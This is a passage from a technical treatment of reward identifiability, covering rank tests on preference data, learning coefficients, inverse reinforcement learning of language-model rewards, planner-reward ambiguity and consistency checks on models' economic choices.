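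For a model that predicts a single number $\theta$ whose true value is zero, $K$ is proportional to $\theta^2$. The range of acceptable values is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the model predicts $\theta^3$ instead, as in the earlier example where the derivative was zero, $K$ is proportional to $\theta^6$ and $\lambda = 1/6$. Making the tolerance a million times stricter narrows the range by a factor of 1,000 in the first model but only 10 in the second. The second model has rank 0 at $\theta = 0$, which wrongly suggests that the data cannot determine $\theta$. Its learning coefficient is small but positive because the data do determine $\theta$, though poorly.

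Each ordinary direction adds one half to the learning coefficient $\lambda$, and an exact ridge adds nothing. A redundant model without crossings therefore has a learning coefficient of half its rank, which is 5.5 for the dippers. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes regions with a lower coefficient as flatter and more degenerate.

The coefficient also appears in the formula for the *free energy*, which is the negative logarithm of the likelihood averaged over the prior. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) gives it as

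$$F_n = n L_n + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1).$$

Here $L_n$ is the average negative log-likelihood at the true parameters, and $m$ is a whole number that exceeds 1 at some crossings. For a regular model with $d$ parameters, $\lambda$ is $d/2$, so $2\lambda$ replaces the number of estimable parameters as a measure of complexity. Smooth reparameterisation leaves $\lambda$ unchanged, whereas ratios of eigenvalues depend on the parameters' units.

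The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ is hard to calculate for real networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for one simple class, and researchers usually estimate the coefficient by sampling parameter values near those of a trained network. *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) proposes a method without sampling. If $K$ grows like $t^{2k}$ at distance $t$ from an exact fit, the Fisher information in that direction grows like $t^{2(k-1)}$. In the $\theta^3$ example, the Fisher information is proportional to $\theta^4$, which gives $k = 3$ and $\lambda = 1/(2k) = 1/6$. The method returned the predicted coefficients on three controlled families of models. For deep networks, its predictions along a training run require an optimiser with a particular symmetry, which the widely used Adam lacks.

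The null vectors are still needed alongside the learning coefficient. The coefficient is a single number for a whole region, so two reward models could have the same coefficient even though the data leave different preferences undetermined in each.

### Freezing the features and testing the last layer

A network's last layer is often a weighted sum,

$$r(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b,$$

where the hidden vector $h(x)$ comes from the layers below. If the analyst freezes those layers and treats $h$ as known, the table of differences in $h$ takes the place of the table of feature differences, and the test for preference comparisons applies unchanged. The number of weights drops from perhaps a billion to a few thousand, so 50,000 comparisons may well be enough for full rank.

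The last layer can have exact redundancies of its own. Many networks end with *layer normalisation*, which shifts and scales the hidden vector so that its entries average zero, then multiplies each entry $i$ by a learned number $g_i$ and adds a constant. If $h$ is the output of this step, the differences satisfy $\sum_i \Delta h_i / g_i = 0$ in every comparison. The vector with entries $1/g_i$ is then a null vector, so the rank is at most one less than the length of $h$.

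If the matrix has full rank, the data determine $w \cdot (h(A) - h(B))$ for any two answers. The separate weights would still not be meaningful, because the entries of a hidden vector seldom correspond to anything a person would name. The result also depends on the frozen features, since another network with different features could fit the same comparisons, pass the same test and rank new answers differently.

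Patel and colleagues use frozen features and describe the ambiguity with inequalities. If $d$ is the preferred answer's features minus the other answer's, acceptable weights must satisfy $\theta \cdot d \ge 0$. For pairs that the model gets wrong or nearly wrong, they require $\theta \cdot d \ge M$ for a positive margin $M$, and they prove that this shrinks the set of acceptable weights. Their recovered rewards also varied less between runs and came closer to the true reward.

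The rank test shows a limit to this argument. The difficult pairs come from the same data set, so they add no rows to the table of differences. Adding any multiple of a null vector to $\theta$ leaves every $\theta \cdot d$ unchanged, so it violates neither kind of inequality. Part of the shrinkage also comes from scale, because a minimum margin rules out small weights even when their proportions are acceptable.

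### Testing one trade-off

Often the analyst wants to know about one particular choice. That comparison meets the gradient criterion if its gradient is orthogonal to every null vector or, equivalently, if that gradient is a linear combination of the recorded comparisons' gradients. The analyst therefore does not need to find 999,950,000 null vectors, and can instead find the combination of the 50,000 recorded gradients closest to the new one and subtract it. The remainder is the part of the new gradient that the data do not constrain.

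In the small network above, each recorded gradient is a multiple of $(1,1,1,0)$. For a padded answer that is one point longer and one point less detailed than a compact one, the gradient is $(1,-1,0.6,0)$. Subtracting the closest multiple, 0.2 times $(1,1,1,0)$, leaves $(0.8,-1.2,0.4,0)$, which has 95% of the gradient's squared length. If the longer answer were two points longer and two points more detailed, the gradient would be $(2,2,2,0)$ and the subtraction would leave nothing.

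*Detecting Underspecification with Local Ensembles* (2019) develops a version of this test for trained networks. The test removes the $m$ directions in which the Hessian has the highest curvature and measures how much of a prediction's gradient lies in the remaining, flatter directions. To first order, this score is proportional to the standard deviation of the prediction when the parameters move at random within those flatter directions. The paper also compared the score with the actual spread of predictions across an ensemble of trained models, and the relationship was weaker on a noisy diabetes data set than on the others. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021) describes the kind of prediction the score is meant to catch, which changes when the network is retrained with a different random seed.

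For a large network the remainder is almost never exactly zero, so the analyst has to judge whether it is small enough to ignore. Its size depends on how the network expresses its reward. In the example, changing $v$ from 1 to 0.1 and multiplying $u_L$ and $u_D$ by 10 leaves every reward the same, but the remainder for the padded answer falls from 95% of the squared length to less than 0.1%. Scores from two networks are therefore not comparable, and a low score does not prove that the data determine the predicted choice. The score is better suited to ranking comparisons within one network. Retraining with several seeds and checking whether the predicted choice changes avoids this scaling problem but takes much more computation.

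### Estimating the spectrum without forming the matrix

For a reward model with a billion parameters and a dataset of 50,000 comparisons, the derivative matrix has 50 trillion entries and would take up about 200 terabytes in single precision. Its rank equals that of a much smaller matrix, which Alexandr and Montúfar identify as the empirical *neural tangent kernel*. For preference data, this smaller matrix has one row and one column per comparison, so it takes up only about 10 gigabytes. Each entry is the inner product of two comparisons' gradients.

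The tester can avoid storing even that. Iterative methods such as Lanczos's find eigenvalues by multiplying a matrix by vectors, and automatic differentiation can do the multiplications without storing the matrix. These methods find the largest eigenvalues most easily. The smallest are the least reliable, partly because the kernel, like the Fisher information, squares the singular values. The tester can therefore estimate how many combinations of parameters the data determine well, but cannot establish that a direction is exactly flat.

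Some approximations save computation by treating each layer separately. Shirodkar uses one called K-FAC, which represents a layer's Fisher information by two small matrices, one for the signals entering the layer and one for the gradients coming back. This is convenient for large networks, but it can hide trade-offs between layers. For example, rescaling a ReLU raises the weights in one layer and lowers them in the next, which leaves the reward unchanged. Changing either layer alone would alter the reward, so a calculation that ignores the link between them gives positive curvature to a direction that is exactly flat.

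### Rewards reconstructed from language models

Several groups have tried to use the text a language model writes to infer the reward it learned in training. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text. They then treated each trained model's outputs as preferable to those of the original model. To reconstruct the reward, they froze the original model and fitted a single linear layer on top, which means the last-layer test would apply directly.

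The reconstructed rewards classified held-out sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. They also worked as training signals. When the researchers trained the smaller model on its reconstructed reward, 4.1% of its outputs were toxic on one benchmark, compared with 4.2% after the original training and 5.6% before it.

Fitting the smaller model's reward for 60 rounds gave 60 versions of the reward model. Eight had an F1 score above 0.80 (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of true cases found). Despite their similar scores, some of the eight penalised toxic sentences heavily, while others mainly gave high rewards to non-toxic ones. Seven versions from a poorly trained language model all scored 0.69 but had different weights.

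Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength because it offers several plausible readings that may correspond to different human preferences, but the experiment gives little support for that interpretation. The versions are snapshots from successive rounds of fitting, so the differences between them need not reflect differences between people. The paper's loss function also keeps falling as rewards spread further apart, so a version that already ranks every pair correctly can lower its loss just by doubling its weights. The score of 0.69 is also weak evidence, because a classifier that puts every sentence in the target class scores 0.67 on a test set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic sentences.

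Equal F1 scores are also a much looser standard than the rank test's. Two reward models can have the same F1 score and make different mistakes, whereas changing the weights along a null vector leaves every recorded choice probability the same. Before concluding that two models with equal F1 scores reward different things, an analyst should remove the differences that don't affect rankings. For the poorly trained smaller model, both kinds of sentence had average rewards above 400, but a constant added to every reward cancels when rewards are compared.

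Scale can mislead in the same way. The successful reward model for the larger language model separated the two groups' averages by 25.7 points, against 10.0 for the smaller one. That ratio of 2.6 overstates how much stronger the larger model's preference is. Relative to the typical spread of rewards within each group, the gaps are 2.7 and 1.9, a ratio of only 1.4. Making the same adjustment for the eight good versions would show how much they really disagree.

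Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from a formula for what training does to a language model. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and training maximises a reward $R$ with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from $\pi_0$, the ideal trained model $\pi_E$ satisfies

$$R(x,\tau) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_E(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_0(\tau \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

for each prompt $x$ and answer $\tau$. The last term depends only on the prompt, so behaviour cannot determine it. Suppose training doubles the probability of one answer and halves that of another to the same prompt. The first answer's reward must then be higher by $\beta \log 4$, or about $1.4\beta$. With unlimited samples, the two models' behaviour would therefore determine every difference in reward between answers to the same prompt, up to the unknown scale $\beta$. This relies on the training having reached its ideal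 solution.

Beigi and colleagues assume they can only sample from the two models. They train a network to pick out the one answer in a set that came from the trained model. The network's rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true ones in every configuration, and language models trained on them won 48% to 52% of comparisons against the originals. The researchers acknowledge that other rewards could produce the same behaviour, and aim only to find one that explains the change. A correlation of 0.89 leaves about a fifth of the variation unexplained, and the method doesn't cover answers that neither model tends to write.

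They then split the network's last hidden vector into many simpler features, each with a direction $d_i$, and give each feature the coefficient $\omega_i = w \cdot d_i$. The resulting scorecard identified, with over 90% precision, outputs that exploited flaws in the reward. Once the features are frozen, the gradient criterion can separately test whether the comparisons determine the coefficients. The data determine $\omega_i$ only if $d_i$ is orthogonal to every null vector of the last layer. If length and detail always rose together in the sampled answers, for example, their coefficients could fail this test. An auditor who deleted the "length" feature to correct a bias towards long answers might then also remove part of the reward for detail.

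## What the test takes for granted about the agent

Every rank in the earlier examples depends on a formula that turns rewards into choices, which is the Bradley-Terry model for comparisons and the soft-optimal rule for longer tasks. Full rank means that the weights are separable if the system chooses by that formula, but it is not evidence that the system does.

As with the reliabilities of AI judges, flipping the signs of the temperature factor $b$ and every weight together changes no prediction. If a system picks the draft that is one point longer 73% of the time, its choices fit a weight of 1 on length with $b = 1$ and a weight of −1 with $b = -1$ equally well. The rank is the same in both cases, so only the assumption that $b$ is positive rules out the second.

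### Dividing behaviour into a reward and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this ambiguity remains even when an observer knows the agent's policy perfectly. They write about people, but the argument applies to any agent whose decision procedure is unknown. They call the procedure a *planner*, a function $p$ that takes a reward $R$ and returns a policy $\pi$, which is a complete account of what the agent does in each state. The observer knows $\pi$ and has to find a pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

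1. *Any reward fits.* Whatever the reward, one planner ignores it and always returns $\pi$. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour therefore rules out no reward at all. Anyone who acts on a guess about the reward risks at least half of the worst possible loss.
2. *Simplicity is the natural way to choose.* Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it.
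3. *No pair is much simpler than the policy itself.* Applying $p$ to $R$ gives the policy, and that takes only a short extra instruction.
4. *Some absurd pairs are almost as simple as the policy.* One combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that takes the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent in fact does.
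5. *Reversing both signs adds almost nothing.* If $(p, R)$ fits, so does $-R$ with a planner that pursues the opposite of the reward it receives.
6. *The pair that people would accept is more complex.* It has to specify every bias precisely, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People also disagree, across cultures and even with their own earlier answers, about which choices are mistakes.

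A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd pairs over the acceptable one. Armstrong and Mindermann support the last premise with examples but do not prove it. Without it, we can still draw the weaker conclusion that we cannot use simplicity to tell a sensible reward from its exact opposite. The word "almost" also allows for a constant that depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right pair has the shortest program, but they would need to know the right pair first.

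The rank test gives a similar result if each comparison has its own unknown bias, so that the log-odds are $b\,(w \cdot x_c) + d_c$. With $C$ comparisons, $k$ weights and a known $b$, there are $k + C$ parameters and the rank is $C$, so the deficiency is $k$. None of the weights can be identified, because changes in the biases can offset any change in the weights.

### Replies to the argument

Other measures of simplicity do not help. Counting running time as well does not rule out the planner that ignores rewards, because it is as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone, or of the planner alone, fails because each absurd pair has either a trivial reward or a trivial planner.

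People judge one another's motives every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. These *normative assumptions*, as they call them, are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The soft-optimal rule is one such assumption. It is too strong for humans, whose mistakes are systematic, but weaker assumptions might be enough.

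Attempts to model the agent more accurately have had mixed results. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a 2019 study that learned the planner from data and met significant practical difficulties. It also cites a 2021 study in which wrong models of human behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced them.

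Evidence from inside the agent could also separate rewards that behaviour cannot. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker. She may want Bob's money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win and think, from his confident play, that he will. These rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. Her algorithm would show which one she has. If she wants the money, it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when her chances are good. If she wants Bob to win, it estimates her chances from his behaviour and calls when her chances are bad. An AI system's program is easier to inspect than a brain, but this method requires knowing what the internal quantities represent, and those in a neural network are not labelled.

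### Which wrong assumptions do harm

Skalse and Abate ask when an analyst who assumes the wrong rule still infers the right reward. They assume unlimited data and allow any reward that depends on the state, the action and the next state. The table gives their main results for two standards of success, which require the inferred reward either to rank all policies correctly or at least to have the right best policies. The *Boltzmann-rational* rule has the same form as the soft-optimal one, but each action's value is calculated as if the agent will behave perfectly from the next step on.

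| Assumed rule | Errors that preserve the ranking | Errors that preserve the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal | Wrong temperature | Wrong temperature, and others with no simple description |
| Boltzmann-rational | Wrong temperature | Any rule that gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest |
| Always the best action | None | None |

Confusing the two noisy rules can reverse a conclusion. Suppose action a leads to a single reply worth 1, and action b leads to a choice of three replies worth 0.5 each. A Boltzmann-rational agent prefers a. A soft-optimal agent at temperature 1 gets a bonus for variety, so it values b at $0.5 + \log 3$, or about 1.6. It picks b 65% of the time. An analyst who assumed the Boltzmann-rational rule would wrongly conclude that b leads to the better reply.

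Errors in the discount factor or the dynamics are worse. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order. They prove that if there is any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one, a distance at which two rewards are nearly unrelated.

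When large rewards almost cancel, a small error in the assumed discount factor can make a gain look like a loss. Suppose opening a file gives a reward of −10 now and 11.2 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 10.08, so opening the file gains 0.08. An analyst who knows the immediate reward but assumes a discount factor of 0.92 will infer a later reward of $10.08/0.92$, or 10.96. At the agent's real discount factor, that is worth only 9.86, so opening the file appears to lose 0.14.

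Skalse and Abate also prove that an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can lead to a very different reward. Their proof uses rewards that leave the agent almost indifferent between all policies, and they suggest excluding such rewards. All these theorems concern the worst case among unrestricted rewards, and limiting the reward to a short list of features may exclude the worst cases. An analyst can check by refitting with slightly different discount factors and seeing whether the weights change much.

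### Adding the discount factor and beliefs

Rawat and Rust describe the econometrician's task as recovering the reward, the discount factor and the agent's beliefs together. Each added parameter can increase the rank deficiency.

If the reward is unrestricted, behaviour gives no information about the discount factor, because Cao and colleagues' formula for constructing a reward from a policy works for every value of $\gamma$. In an environment with $n$ states, treating $\gamma$ as unknown therefore raises the deficiency from $n$ to $n + 1$.

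Features can help. Suppose a system at temperature 1 decides whether to take an action that brings one unit of some benefit, with weight $w$, after $k$ steps. If nothing else differs, the log-odds are $\gamma^k w$. Choices with a delay of one step determine only the product $\gamma w$. Adding choices with a delay of two steps gives

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} \gamma & \gamma^2 \\ w & 2\gamma w \end{pmatrix},$$

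with rows for $w$ and $\gamma$. The determinant is $\gamma^2 w$, so both parameters are estimable unless $w$ is zero.

This result depends on value shrinking by the same factor at each step. Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence that people discount *hyperbolically*, which in its simplest form means dividing a reward by $1 + hk$, where $k$ is the delay in steps. Suppose the log-odds are 1.2 for a delay of one step and 0.96 for two. The exponential model fits exactly with $\gamma = 0.8$ and $w = 1.5$, and the hyperbolic model fits exactly with $h = 1/3$ and $w = 1.6$. The derivative matrix has full rank for both models. For a delay of ten steps, they predict log-odds of 0.16 and 0.37 respectively, so choices with longer delays would help show which model is wrong.

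There is a similar trade-off between the agent's beliefs and its reward weights. In the earlier help-desk example, the log-odds of trying to open the file were $w_1$ when the file system worked and $w_1 + w_2$ when it was broken, if the assistant knew which. Suppose instead that in the broken environment the assistant still believes the system works with probability $q$. The log-odds there become $w_1 + (1-q)w_2$. With three parameters and only two log-odds, the derivative matrix for $(w_1, w_2, q)$ has the null vector $(0,\ w_2,\ 1-q)$. Choice rates of 73% and 27% gave $w_2 = -2$ before, but they give $w_2 = -4$ if $q$ is 0.5. Telling the agent the probabilities, as Helzner did in some choices, removes the trade-off only if the agent believes them.

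### An agent that always takes the best action

Rawat and Rust point out that a perfectly rational agent's policy is deterministic, apart from ties. A model that assumes perfect rationality therefore cannot explain why two agents with the same reward act differently in the same state. The rank test also does not work on a deterministic policy.

Suppose accuracy has weight 1 and length has weight $w$, and a padded draft is $k$ points longer than a compact one but one point less accurate. An agent that always chooses the draft with the higher reward picks the padded one when $kw > 1$. As $w$ increases, the probability of that choice jumps from 0 to 1 at $w = 1/k$. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. The test therefore gives rank 0 on either side of the jump, even though the choice shows whether $w$ is above or below $1/k$.

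The agent's choices can narrow the range of $w$. If the agent picks the compact draft when $k = 1$ and the padded draft when $k = 2$, then $w$ lies between 0.5 and 1. A comparison with $k = 4/3$ would show whether $w$ is above or below 0.75. Ten comparisons that each halve the interval would reduce its width from 0.5 to about 0.0005.

For such an agent, the tester can return to the table of feature differences $X$. Each choice shows only which side of a boundary the weights lie on, as with the noise-free answers in Shi and Knox's method, and no choice limits how far the weights can move along a null vector of $X$. If $X$ has full rank, the set of weights consistent with the choices contains no complete line, though it may still be wide. Once the tester has fixed the scale, linear programming can find the range of each weight.

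Even if we know every best action, many different rewards could explain them. An agent that values three options at 3, 2 and 1 always takes the first, and so does one that values them at 3, 1 and 2. If the first option is removed, the first agent takes the second option and the other takes the third. Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs of rewards exist in every environment except those with a single state and two actions.

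### Consistency checks on language models

Experiments can test whether language models choose consistently enough for any of these formulas to apply. In a July 2026 study, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios. Each prompt gave the expected return and standard deviation of options A and B, and the model had to answer with one letter.

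Before it writes each word or word fragment, a language model computes a score, or *logit*, for every candidate. It then picks one by the same exponential formula as a soft-optimal agent making a single choice. At a sampling temperature of 1, the score for "A" minus the score for "B" is therefore the log-odds of choosing A. Buchanan and Foster read these scores directly from seven models with public weights. For five closed models they repeated the questions, usually 20 times or more, and estimated the log-odds from the answers. (At a sampling temperature of zero, choices would reveal only which option ranks higher.)

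They assumed that each score is a positive multiple $\kappa$ of the portfolio's utility, plus a constant, and that the utility is

$$V = \mu - \beta(\mu^2 + \sigma^2),$$

where $\mu$ is the return, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $\beta$ the aversion to risk. The portfolios varied enough to separate $\kappa$ from $\beta$. But the assumption that a higher score means a higher value is itself a normative assumption, even though the scores are visible. The study tested six consequences of treating the scores as stable utilities. Each test gives 1 for perfect consistency.

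| Check | What it requires | Range over the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The answer is one of the letters offered | 0.76–1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely choices | 0.00–0.84 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with higher return and lower risk is the likelier choice | 1.00 |
| Transitivity | Choices do not go round in a circle | 0.86–1.00 |
| Continuity | Gradual improvement of a portfolio passes through a point of indifference | 1.00 |
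| Independence | Adding a clearly worse third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.12–0.92 |

Models score low on reflexivity mostly because they favour one position or letter. For the other pairwise checks, the study removed this effect by showing each pair twice, with the portfolios swapped. If position adds a constant $a$ to the log-odds, the two versions give $w \cdot x + a$ and $-w \cdot x + a$, and half their difference is $w \cdot x$. The high scores on these checks are based on the corrected values, so they do not describe how a model answers a question shown once.

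Among the seven open models in Buchanan and Foster's appendix, position alone determined the choice in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk and in 42% of pairs with equal estimated utility, but never when one portfolio was better on both. These results contradict their claim that position bias has "no economic consequence" because models show it only when the portfolios are identical. Asking four models to reason before answering increased the estimated position effect in each.

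The independence scores are a problem for anyone using pairwise weights to predict choices from longer lists. The lowest, 0.12 for Gemma 4, corresponds to a 15-fold change in the odds. But the index measures absolute changes in log-odds, so a model with weak preferences can score well without being especially consistent. Llama 3.1 8B has the smallest $\kappa$ and the highest scores for both reflexivity and independence, while Gemma 4 has the largest $\kappa$ and close to the lowest scores.

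Rewording the prompt changed the estimates substantially. When the researchers replaced sentences with a compact table, $\beta$ fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 for Ministral 3 8B, and from 0.0091 to 0.00015 for Llama 3.1 8B. For a choice between a portfolio with a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20% and a riskier one with 14% and 35%, Ministral's estimated chance of choosing the riskier one rises from 38% under the original wording to 55% under the compact one. Both wordings used the same portfolio pairs, so a rank calculated from the portfolios alone could not have revealed the difference.

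The method does work when a model has the assumed kind of preference. The researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards $\beta$ values of 0.0001 and 0.0045, and recovered 0.000087 and 0.00456 from new pairs. (They report that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their published standard errors both estimates are more than three standard errors away.)

### What to check before trusting a rank

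1. **Swap positions and labels.** Show every pair in both orders, and add a position effect to the model as a parameter. One constant shared by all comparisons does not make the weights inseparable, because no weights can raise the log-odds of both a pair and its mirror image.
2. **Reword the question.** Refit the weights under each wording. If they change by more than their standard errors, they describe the wording as well as the system.
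3. **Look for circles and context effects.** Test sets of three options in pairs, then add a clearly worse option to some pairs. A failure on circles rules out any single reward for those options, while a context effect limits the weights to menus like those tested.
4. **Vary what the formula assumes.** In sequential tasks, use at least three delays, state the probabilities in some of the choices, and refit with other discount factors.
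5. **Recover known weights.** Train a copy of the system towards chosen weights and see whether the procedure finds them.

Passing all five checks would make the assumed formula more credible, but it would not rule out a reversed reward paired with a reversed planner, because that pair predicts the same behaviour in every check.

### Situations missing from the data

A soft-optimal agent would eventually try everything, but a finite record can miss rare actions. Suppose the help-desk assistant never opened the file in 1,000 conversations. We can infer that it opens the file very rarely, probably in less than 0.3% of conversations. If the reward is unrestricted, we cannot tell from the record whether the assistant would give short or long replies with the file open. Modelling the reward as a weighted sum of features fills this gap by assuming that each weight is the same everywhere, but full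 rank does not confirm that assumption. The assistant might also have lacked permission to open files, in which case the record is no evidence of whether it wanted to.

Changes in the dynamics can expose a further ambiguity. Suppose opening a file brings up the right record half the time. A reward of 2 for the right record and 0 for the wrong one predicts the same behaviour as a reward of 1 for either record. If a better search tool raises the success rate to 90%, opening the file is worth 1.8 under the first reward and 1 under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the dynamics, however small, two unrestricted rewards that fitted the old behaviour equally well can rank policies in opposite ways.

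Researchers who study travel face the same problem when they use observed trips to predict the effect of a toll or a closed road. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) warns that a model can match the paths people take without recovering their preferences. Testing the model on held-out trips checks its predictions only for the same population, the same network and the kinds of action in the data. The paper argues that researchers need either an actual intervention or data generated from known preferences to assess whether a model has recovered the reward.

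## What to do when weights cannot be separated

When the rank test shows that some weights cannot be separated, the easiest steps are to report only what the data determine and to check whether the rest matters for the intended use. If it does, the analyst can fix the undetermined values by convention, collect data that separate the weights, or look for actions that have acceptable results whatever those values are.

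### Reporting combinations instead of weights

Suppose the analyst in the length-and-detail example has 1,000 choices for each of the four comparisons and knows that the temperature is 1. A useful report of the fit would look like this.

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Weight on accuracy, $w_A$ | 1.00 (standard error 0.05) |
| Combined weight, $w_L + w_D$ | 1.00 (standard error 0.03) |
| Split, $w_L - w_D$ | Not determined |
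| Null vector (accuracy, length, detail) | (0, 1, −1) |
| Cause | No comparison varied length and detail separately |
| Predictable choices | Pairs in which length and detail differ by the same amount |
| Unpredictable choices | All other pairs, such as a padded draft against a compact one |
| Assumptions | Bradley-Terry choice rule, temperature 1, no penalty in the fit |

Reporting the null vector lets a reader find every other set of weights that fits equally well, by adding multiples of the vector to the fitted set. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, recommends this kind of disclosure for economic models. If an analyst has fixed some values by convention, a reader cannot work out from the published model alone which other settings were equivalent.

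If the temperature is unknown, the analyst can report the ratio of $w_L + w_D$ to $w_A$, which is 1.00 here with a standard error of 0.05. Gao warns that dividing by one coefficient distorts the results when that coefficient may be close to zero. Scaling the vector of estimable combinations to length 1 avoids the problem.

### Whether the ambiguity matters

The gradient criterion shows whether the data determine the prediction for a choice between two options. Sequential tasks need more care, but some uses are safe even when the reward is unrestricted and the analyst has observed only one environment.

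Weights that cannot be separated can still be used safely to compare two policies in that environment. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves that every reward that fits the behaviour gives the same difference in value between the two policies, because potential shaping shifts the value of every policy equally. At temperature 1, the analyst can use the logarithm of the agent's choice probabilities as the reward. In the help-desk example, the logarithms add up to −0.92 for carrying on from memory and replying briefly, and to −2.92 for opening the file and replying at length. The difference is 2, as it is under both Reward 1 and Reward 2.

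Rewards that behaviour cannot separate also give the same predictions when the agent loses an option and nothing else changes, as Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) show in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*. If a new rule bans short replies, both rewards predict that the assistant will carry on from memory 73% of the time. The predictions also agree after a known bonus is added to an action, but usually not after a percentage change in its reward. Raising the reward for opening the file by 10% adds nothing under Reward 1, where that reward is 0, and adds 0.5 under Reward 2, where it is 5.

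Predicting behaviour under new dynamics is harder. Rolland and colleagues give a rank condition for an analyst who has observed agents in two environments and wants to predict behaviour in a third. Let $M_{12}$ be the matrix from their test for two environments, which has $2n$ columns for $n$ states. For each action $a$, form the block

$$\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_a & I-\gamma_2T^2_a & 0 \\ I-\gamma_1T^1_a & 0 & I-\gamma_3T^3_a \end{pmatrix}$$

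and stack the blocks to get $M_{123}$. Any reward that fits both observed agents will produce the right behaviour in the third environment exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank} M_{123} = \operatorname{rank} M_{12} + n.$$

Two environments leave $2n - \operatorname{rank} M_{12}$ free directions in the reward, and three leave $3n - \operatorname{rank} M_{123}$. The condition makes these numbers equal, so observing an agent in the third environment would not narrow down the reward further. If the condition fails, some reward fits both observed agents but gives the wrong policy in the third environment. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the equivalent condition is that every null vector of the observed environments is also a null vector of the third.

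Rolland and colleagues tested this on the windy grid, which has 400 states, each combining a position with a wind direction. The condition held once they used four agents with different wind distributions, although the reward was still ambiguous. An agent trained on the recovered reward then behaved optimally under a wind distribution that none of the four had faced. They conjecture that the number of agents needed is linked to the number of wind directions. This is plausible because any distribution over four directions is a weighted combination of four sufficiently different ones.

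The investment model gives a similar result. None of the 248 directions that the two firms left undetermined affected behaviour when the productivity variation was 0.6 instead of 0.02 or 0.04. For changes in the discount factor, observing agents with two discount factors is enough to predict behaviour at any third if one action commutes with all the others, meaning that taking it before or after another action leads to the same distribution of states. Moves on a grid fail this requirement at the edges, but the rank condition still held, so the requirement is sufficient but not necessary.

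### Fixing values by convention

Economists usually fix the reward for one *anchor action* in each state. Kang shows how to derive the other rewards when the anchor's reward is zero and the temperature is 1.

1. The log-odds of each action against the anchor action $a_s$ give the difference in their long-run values.
2. The value of each state satisfies
$$V(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s, a_s] - \log \pi(a_s \mid s),$$
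and these equations have exactly one solution. The more rarely the agent takes the anchor action, the more its other options must be worth.
3. The state values and the differences together give the long-run value of every action. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state leaves the immediate reward.

Choosing an anchor can look like choosing units. Suppose three analysts study the help-desk assistant. Two of them set the reward for opening the file to zero, but one also sets the reward for long replies to zero, while the other does this for short replies. The third follows another common convention and makes the rewards in each state average zero.

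| | Long replies worth 0 | Short replies worth 0 | Average of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Open file | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Short reply, closed | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Long reply, closed | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Short reply, open | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Long reply, open | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| **Chance of carrying on, system working** | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| **Chance of carrying on, system broken** | 73% | 50% | 62% |

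All three rewards fit the observed behaviour perfectly, but their predictions differ when the file system breaks and both actions lead to state A. They differ because each convention divides the appeal of opening the file differently between the action itself and the replies that follow, although none of the analysts meant to assume anything about that division.

The same thing happens in applied work. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) studies farmers who choose between corn and soybeans, and sets the soybean payoff to zero. It shows that the fitted corn payoff then includes both corn's real advantage over soybeans and an artificial term. This term is the discounted difference between what soybeans would earn next year after corn and what they would earn after soybeans. If they would earn 30 more after corn and the discount factor is 0.95, this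 year's fitted corn payoff is 28.5 too high.

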